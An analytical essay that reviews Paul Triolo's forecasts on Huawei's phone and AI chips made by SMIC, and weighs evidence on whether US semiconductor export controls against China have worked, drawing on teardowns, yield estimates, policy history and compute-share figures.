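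The Financial Times' *Huawei's big comeback tests limits of US chip controls*, from about the same time, similarly reports that SMIC was expanding and Huawei had dedicated production lines due to start that year, but demand for Chinese AI chips still exceeded supply. SMIC is also licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to another Chinese foundry, Hua Hong, on government orders, according to *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026). This should eventually add capacity, but more wafers will not be enough, because AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei stockpiled from South Korea before the US restricted sales in December 2024.

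### How Triolo's forecasts turned out

If Triolo's September 2023 warning meant that Huawei would struggle to release more phones like the Mate 60 Pro, it was wrong. Huawei released the Pura 70 in 2024 with a new processor, the Kirin 9010, and then the Mate 70 with the Kirin 9020. Tech Wire Asia's *SMIC Huawei defying sanctions leading the 5nm revolution* (2024) credits the Mate 60 Pro with a 50% rise in Chinese shipments in 2023. This gives the phone too much credit, because it was on sale for only the last four months of the year.

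SMIC made both processors on N+2, the same process it used for the Kirin 9000s. Triolo judged the Pura 70's processor only marginally better than its predecessor. The phone's storage memory was a more notable change. Industry reports traced it to the Chinese manufacturer YMTC, whereas the Mate 60 had used SK Hynix chips. Some estimates put the share of Chinese parts in certain versions at 90%, although analysts disagreed about how to count them.

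Triolo's actual words were that repeating the success would be difficult as the leading edge moved on, and that prediction was more accurate. Huawei's phones stayed on the same process for more than two years. In May 2025 Huawei launched a laptop, the MateBook Fold, amid reports in China that its Kirin X90 processor was the country's first 5nm chip. TechInsights examined the chip and found that it was made on N+2 again. Sankar believed at the time that SMIC's next process was still on a pilot line, with yields below 20%.

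Triolo's prediction that 7nm yields would rise in 2024 looks correct. Sankar's estimates rose from under 40% to between 60% and 70%. The Ascend figures also suggest an increase, although the second Ascend figure is Triolo's own. In the 2026 interview, he put the yield above 90% for SMIC's phone chips and much lower for its AI chips.

The first of these is a strong claim. Huawei's recent phone processors measure about 140 mm², and for 90% of them to work, SMIC would need no more than about 0.075 defects per cm², roughly the level SemiAnalysis attributed to TSMC in 2023. SMIC might have reached that level on N+2 after three years of practice. It is less plausible for N+3, which is newer and needs more patterning. Triolo did not say which process he meant and, as with his other estimates, gave no source that others could check.

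Early in 2024 he also forecast that by 2025 Huawei would probably have a full range of largely Chinese-made chips, especially if SMIC reached "some type of" 5nm process. Much of that range arrived, with Ascend chips for AI, Kunpeng chips for servers, the X90 for laptops and several generations of Kirin for phones. Whether SMIC reached 5nm depends on the definition. The Mate 80 series, released at the end of 2025, were the first phones with a processor made on SMIC's N+3 process, the Kirin 9030. STEEL Team and colleagues took one apart at SemiAnalysis's new laboratory and measured a density of 113 million transistors per mm², slightly above the 108 million of TSMC's 6nm process. They class N+3 as a third-generation 7nm process. In 2023 SemiAnalysis had expected SMIC's 5nm process to exceed 130 million.

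Triolo had revised his expectations by then. In his November 2024 article, he wrote that N+3 could come close to the density of TSMC's 6nm or Samsung's 5nm process, which is almost exactly what the teardown found.

The teardown also found that the finest wires in the Kirin 9030 are 32.5nm apart, compared with about 40nm on N+2. That is too close for a single round of line doubling, so SMIC has to do two. Estimates of the added cost differ. Patel and his co-authors had estimated that making 5nm chips without EUV would raise the cost of processing a wafer by only about 20%, before any loss of yield, because lithography accounts for about 30% of that cost. The engineers cited by Asia Times thought each chip could cost several times as much as one made with EUV.

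The new processor is much better than the Kirin 9020 but well behind its rivals. Its graphics are at least 70% faster, and overall it performs about as well as the processors in leading Android phones from three years earlier. Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5. Some of that gap comes from Huawei's core designs, which are also a few generations behind. The memory is still partly foreign. The phones that STEEL Team and colleagues opened contained recent Samsung chips, and some contained chips from the Chinese manufacturer CXMT.

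Triolo's view that Chinese EUV was some years off has held so far, but his dates have changed. Early in 2024 he expected volume production with some form of EUV between 2027 and 2030. By that November, industry observers had told him that a prototype was already being tested, and he thought trial production could begin in 2026 and full production in 2027 if everything went well, though he advised caution about all of this. In December 2025 he and Kuo (2025) discussed reported breakthroughs in *Paul Triolo on Nvidia H200s, Chinese EUV Breakthroughs*. Six months later SMIC was still making its best phone processor with DUV machines. Huawei's published plans run to 2031, and STEEL Team and colleagues see a possible role for EUV only in the last year, as one of three ways Huawei might reach its density target.

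## Did the chip show that the controls had failed?

Many who took the Mate 60 Pro as proof that the controls had failed wanted more controls. In the Washington Post on 2 September 2023, Triolo predicted "much stronger calls" for tighter licensing of Huawei's American suppliers, which could still sell it chips unrelated to 5G. Four days later Mike Gallagher, the Republican who chaired the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for an end to all US technology exports to Huawei and SMIC, as BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported.

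### The case for tighter controls

On 14 September ten House Republicans sent the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) seven demands, including that it revoke every licence to supply Huawei or SMIC and refuse new ones, whatever the level of technology. They also asked for criminal charges against executives and for "full blocking sanctions" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *McCaul Leads House Chairs Urging Action Against Huawei and SMIC*, 2023). In a letter to Raimondo dated the same day, Senator Marco Rubio argued that the US had had Huawei "on the ropes" until her department let companies such as Qualcomm and Intel sell it less advanced chips (Senator Rubio's office, 2023).

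The licensing record supports them. Between November 2020 and April 2021 the Commerce Department approved licences worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers and nearly $42 billion for SMIC's. Gregory Allen, an analyst of AI and export controls, cites these figures in CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* and attributes the approvals partly to the wording of the 2020 rule on SMIC. Under that rule, officials were to refuse only "uniquely required" equipment, and a factory moving from 14nm to 7nm can sometimes reuse more than 90% of its machines. Suppliers pointed this out in their applications, and officials applied the rule as written. American toolmakers also did not always need a licence for machines they built in Singapore or Malaysia. In August 2021 the department began to refuse nearly all applications for SMIC's most advanced plants, but by then SMIC had been buying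 equipment for years.

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis went further, writing that toolmakers were still selling SMIC nearly everything they offered, and that SMIC was lying to them by ordering machines for 28nm lines and using them for 7nm. One of Allen's industry sources called illegal diversion of parts and materials "rampant", but others said the rumours about complete machines were entirely false. The gap in the lithography rules is easier to confirm. Dutch restrictions left out ASML's 1980i scanners, which can make 7nm chips. SemiAnalysis wanted limits on these scanners, most other kinds of chipmaking equipment, servicing, photoresists and masks.

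The memory manufacturer YMTC offers a rough test of how well this would have worked. In December 2022 the US imposed on it the kind of blanket ban that the Republicans later wanted for SMIC. The next month YMTC laid off thousands of employees and dropped its plans for a 232-layer memory chip. But by autumn 2023 it was reportedly preparing to restart advanced production with subsidies, Dutch and Japanese machines, and improving Chinese ones. It had also been preparing since 2019, with more than 800 staff working to remove American suppliers.

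A blanket ban could clearly do damage, but the US could not make it last without its allies. Allen doubted that even a complete ban on sales to SMIC would shut its two advanced factories. He thought they could clearly be forced to close only if the US, Japan and the Netherlands together suddenly restricted exports to all of China, especially raw materials.

### The "nuclear option" and the October 2023 rules

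Triolo called the proposed blocking sanctions a "nuclear option". They would have cut Huawei and SMIC off from the US financial system and from foreign banks that usually comply with US sanctions. He told The China Project that this would make it harder for both companies to buy components and equipment, and for SMIC to get its existing machines serviced. He thought the Biden administration was unlikely to agree, because sanctions could "scuttle the diplomatic thaw" with Beijing and bring serious retaliation against American firms in China.

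He was right about the administration. On 4 October Raimondo told a Senate committee that reports about the chip were "incredibly disturbing" and that "we need different tools" to enforce the controls (Lim, *Why U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is calling Huawei’s new phone*, 2023). Two days later Gallagher and Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, repeated the demand for blocking sanctions. They blamed the bureaucracy rather than the export controls themselves, and asked what intelligence had changed Raimondo's mind since September (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *McCaul, Gallagher Urge White House to Rectify Commerce's Export Control Failures*, 2023). The administration never imposed the sanctions. In November 2024 McCaul was still asking BIS to inspect SMIC's factories (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *McCaul Demands Commerce’s BIS Verify SMIC is Not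 Violating U.S. Export Controls*).

On 17 October 2023, BIS tightened the rules it had issued a year earlier. It extended them to more types of chipmaking equipment, including the older ASML scanners, and changed the test for which AI chips need a licence. It also required a licence to sell those chips anywhere in the world to a company headquartered in China, and put two Chinese AI chip designers and their subsidiaries on the Entity List. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) gives the purpose as closing loopholes and keeping the controls effective.

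The phone may have influenced the rules, but it was probably not the main reason for them. BIS mentioned neither Huawei nor SMIC in its announcement, and much of the package dealt with AI chips that China was buying rather than making.

It is hard to tell how much the tightening achieved. SemiAnalysis had forecast that SMIC would have a true 5nm chip in 2025 or 2026 if nothing changed, but SMIC's newest process is still less dense than it expected. Allen thought SMIC would probably soon be able to make 35,000 7nm wafers a month, well above Sankar's estimate of about 20,000 for mid-2025. Later controls may explain both shortfalls, but the forecasts may also have been too optimistic.

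### Moving the goalposts

Triolo wrote in American Affairs that the October 2023 rules were "again moving the goalposts", and reported that the chip industry had felt the same about the 16/14nm limit in 2022. Nvidia paid to redesign chips without knowing how long it could sell them. In 2023 BIS restricted the chips that Nvidia had redesigned to comply with the 2022 rules, and in April 2025 the Trump administration told the company that it needed a licence for the H20, which it had designed to comply with the 2023 rules.

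BIS had a good reason to change the test for AI chips. Under the 2022 rules, a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded limits on both its computing performance and the speed of its links to other chips, which was set at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia cut the link speed to 400 without reducing computing performance, so it could sell nearly the same chips to China. In 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed condition and added a limit on performance density, which is computing performance relative to the size of the chip. Without the density limit, a company could have split a restricted chip into several smaller ones. If the aim was to limit China's computing power, BIS had to change the threshold to keep pursuing it.

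Triolo's early 2026 essay, *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, also proposes a sliding scale for thresholds. They would rise as the industry advances, so that "advanced" manufacturing might now mean 3nm or 2nm. He mainly objects that Washington keeps restricting older technology and changes the rules unpredictably. He points out that nobody in the industry regarded 16/14nm as cutting-edge even in 2022. But US officials chose that limit to hold China well behind the cutting edge, and Triolo's scale would give up that aim.

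Washington has also since moved towards the looser controls that Triolo favours. In December 2025 President Trump approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20.

### Behind whom, and compared with what?

Raimondo told CBS News in April 2024 that the phone's chip was "years behind what we have in the United States" and that this showed the controls were working, according to Hawkins and Diaz (2024), in *Huawei’s 7-nanometer chip breakthrough is ‘years behind what we have’*. Her comparison holds for chips that American companies design, but TSMC was making the best of those in Taiwan. Six months earlier, McCaul and Gallagher had complained that SMIC was more advanced than any foundry based in the US.

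SMIC was behind TSMC before the controls began, so a gap between them does not by itself show that the controls caused it. The evidence that the controls set Huawei back is much stronger. In late 2018 only Huawei and Apple were selling phones with 7nm processors. By 2023 Huawei had gone back from 5nm to 7nm, about five years behind the state of the art in manufacturing. It almost certainly would not have done so if it could still have used TSMC.

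It is harder to say what would have happened to SMIC. Allen's sources told him that SMIC had planned to develop an EUV process with European research laboratories. Without controls, SMIC would probably have had better equipment, but it would have lacked its most important customer, because Huawei would have stayed with TSMC. Allen concluded that the gap between China's best chip manufacturing and the rest of the world's had narrowed despite the controls.

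This is why he rejected both simpler readings of the phone. The October 2022 rules were meant to push Chinese chipmaking back below the 14nm level by cutting off machines, parts and expertise, and SMIC had advanced instead. But SMIC had been working on N+2 since at least early 2020, and Japan and the Netherlands did not bring in their own restrictions until July and September 2023. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, mostly from those two countries, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. The phone showed that the controls had come too late and still had gaps, but in Allen's view it did not show that they were strategically useless.

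That seems the soundest reading of the evidence available in 2023, but it leaves open what the controls were for. If they were meant to keep SMIC from making 7nm chips, they had failed before the phone went on sale. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that they are mainly about AI, because training advanced systems takes enormous computing power. On that view, a phone processor matters only as a sign of how many AI chips China will be able to make.

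### The costs

In 2026 Triolo objected that Washington had never done a cost-benefit analysis of the October 2022 controls. He cited a 2024 New York Fed study, which found that export controls impose significant costs on the American companies whose technology they are meant to protect. He also thinks the controls helped those companies' Chinese rivals. He told AI Proem that when American toolmakers withdrew their staff from Chinese factories, Japanese and Chinese competitors gained access to the American machines and learned from them. He said that Naura and other Chinese toolmakers had since qualified to supply TSMC, Intel and Micron. In American Affairs (2026) he wrote that an era of Chinese "ascendancy" in chipmaking equipment had arrived.

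Chinese toolmakers have grown, but some of that growth came before the rules Triolo blames for it. Fuller, the Copenhagen professor, estimated that their share of the Chinese market rose from 8.5% in 2020 to 25% in the first ten months of 2022, though mostly in equipment for older chips. The earlier measures against Huawei and SMIC probably contributed more to the growth than those of October 2022.

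Triolo also leaves out American gains. SemiAnalysis estimated that Apple sold 35 to 45 million more iPhones because of the restrictions on Huawei, worth over $20 billion a year. Those sales don't help Applied Materials or Lam Research, but they belong in any estimate of what the controls cost the US. Triolo gives no total, and his consultancy works for companies that bear the costs.

The largest drawback he describes is Chinese retaliation. Since 4 April 2025, China has required export licences for seven rare earth elements and magnets containing them. Chipmaking machines use these magnets, and manufacturers line etching chambers with materials containing yttrium, one of the seven. US missile guidance systems also need the magnets, and Triolo does not expect Beijing to license magnet exports for military use.

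He blames US export controls for this, but the timing suggests that tariffs mattered at least as much. China announced the licensing two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs on 2 April, and on the same day it announced its own retaliatory tariffs. Triolo has a stronger case for the expansion that October, which came ten days after Washington extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China had also been restricting other minerals since 2023, so the chip controls probably contributed, though they weren't the only cause.

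### The controls in 2026

When AI Proem's host asked Triolo in mid-2026 whether the controls had worked, he said they had "of course" held back China's ability to make AI chips as good as Nvidia's. He thought "the jury's still out" on AI models, because the best Chinese models were only a few months behind the American ones. He doubted that a lead of two or three months mattered, and he weighed that lead against the stronger Chinese toolmakers and the rare-earth restrictions.

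The best case for the controls starts from the point he concedes. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, compared the two companies' published plans. Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be 17 times as powerful by late 2027. He then estimated total output, deliberately assuming that Huawei would make at least twice as many chips as public estimates suggested:

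| Year | Huawei AI chips (assumed) | Nvidia AI chips (assumed) | Huawei's chips as a share of Nvidia's | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.8 million | 4.5 million | 18% | 5% |
| 2026 | 2 million | 6.75 million | 30% | 4% |
| 2027 | 4 million | 10.1 million | 40% | 2% |

Even with five times as many chips, Huawei falls further behind, because each Nvidia chip improves so much faster.

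More recent estimates are lower still. In 2026 Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that Nvidia had 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and got nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together those figures imply that Huawei produced about 0.5% as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Chinese memory production to narrow the memory gap to 11 times by 2028, but it expects the gap in computing power per gigabyte to widen to nine times, so Huawei would still reach only about 1%.

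Chinese companies also use foreign chips, so Huawei's output understates their computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts their share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5% at the end of 2025, counting Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips. Each of the largest American cloud companies owned more than that, and the Chinese share had been falling.

These figures make it very hard to argue that the controls have had little effect on China's supply of computing power. They do not prove that the controls caused the whole gap, since Nvidia was well ahead before 2022. But the controls stop Huawei from using TSMC's factories and SMIC from buying EUV machines, and both restrictions limit how good Huawei's chips can be. McGuire also calculated that importing three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce by itself in any year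 before 2028 or 2029. Such imports would matter much less if Huawei were close to catching up.

The shortage appears to affect Chinese AI models too. DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, has repeatedly named computing power as its main constraint. GovCon Wire's *US Rules Create Chip Bottleneck for China’s AI Push* summarises a Wall Street Journal report from January 2026 in which other Chinese developers said that a lack of advanced chips was slowing them down.

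Triolo can fairly reply that Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier anyway. But they did not do it on Chinese chips alone. Triolo himself says they could still train their models on Nvidia chips rented in Japan and Southeast Asia. McGuire says TSMC also made nearly three million dies for Huawei's AI chips in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls. The gap between Chinese and American models may therefore be small less because computing power matters little than because the controls let so much of it through, which is close to what the House Republicans were complaining about in 2023.
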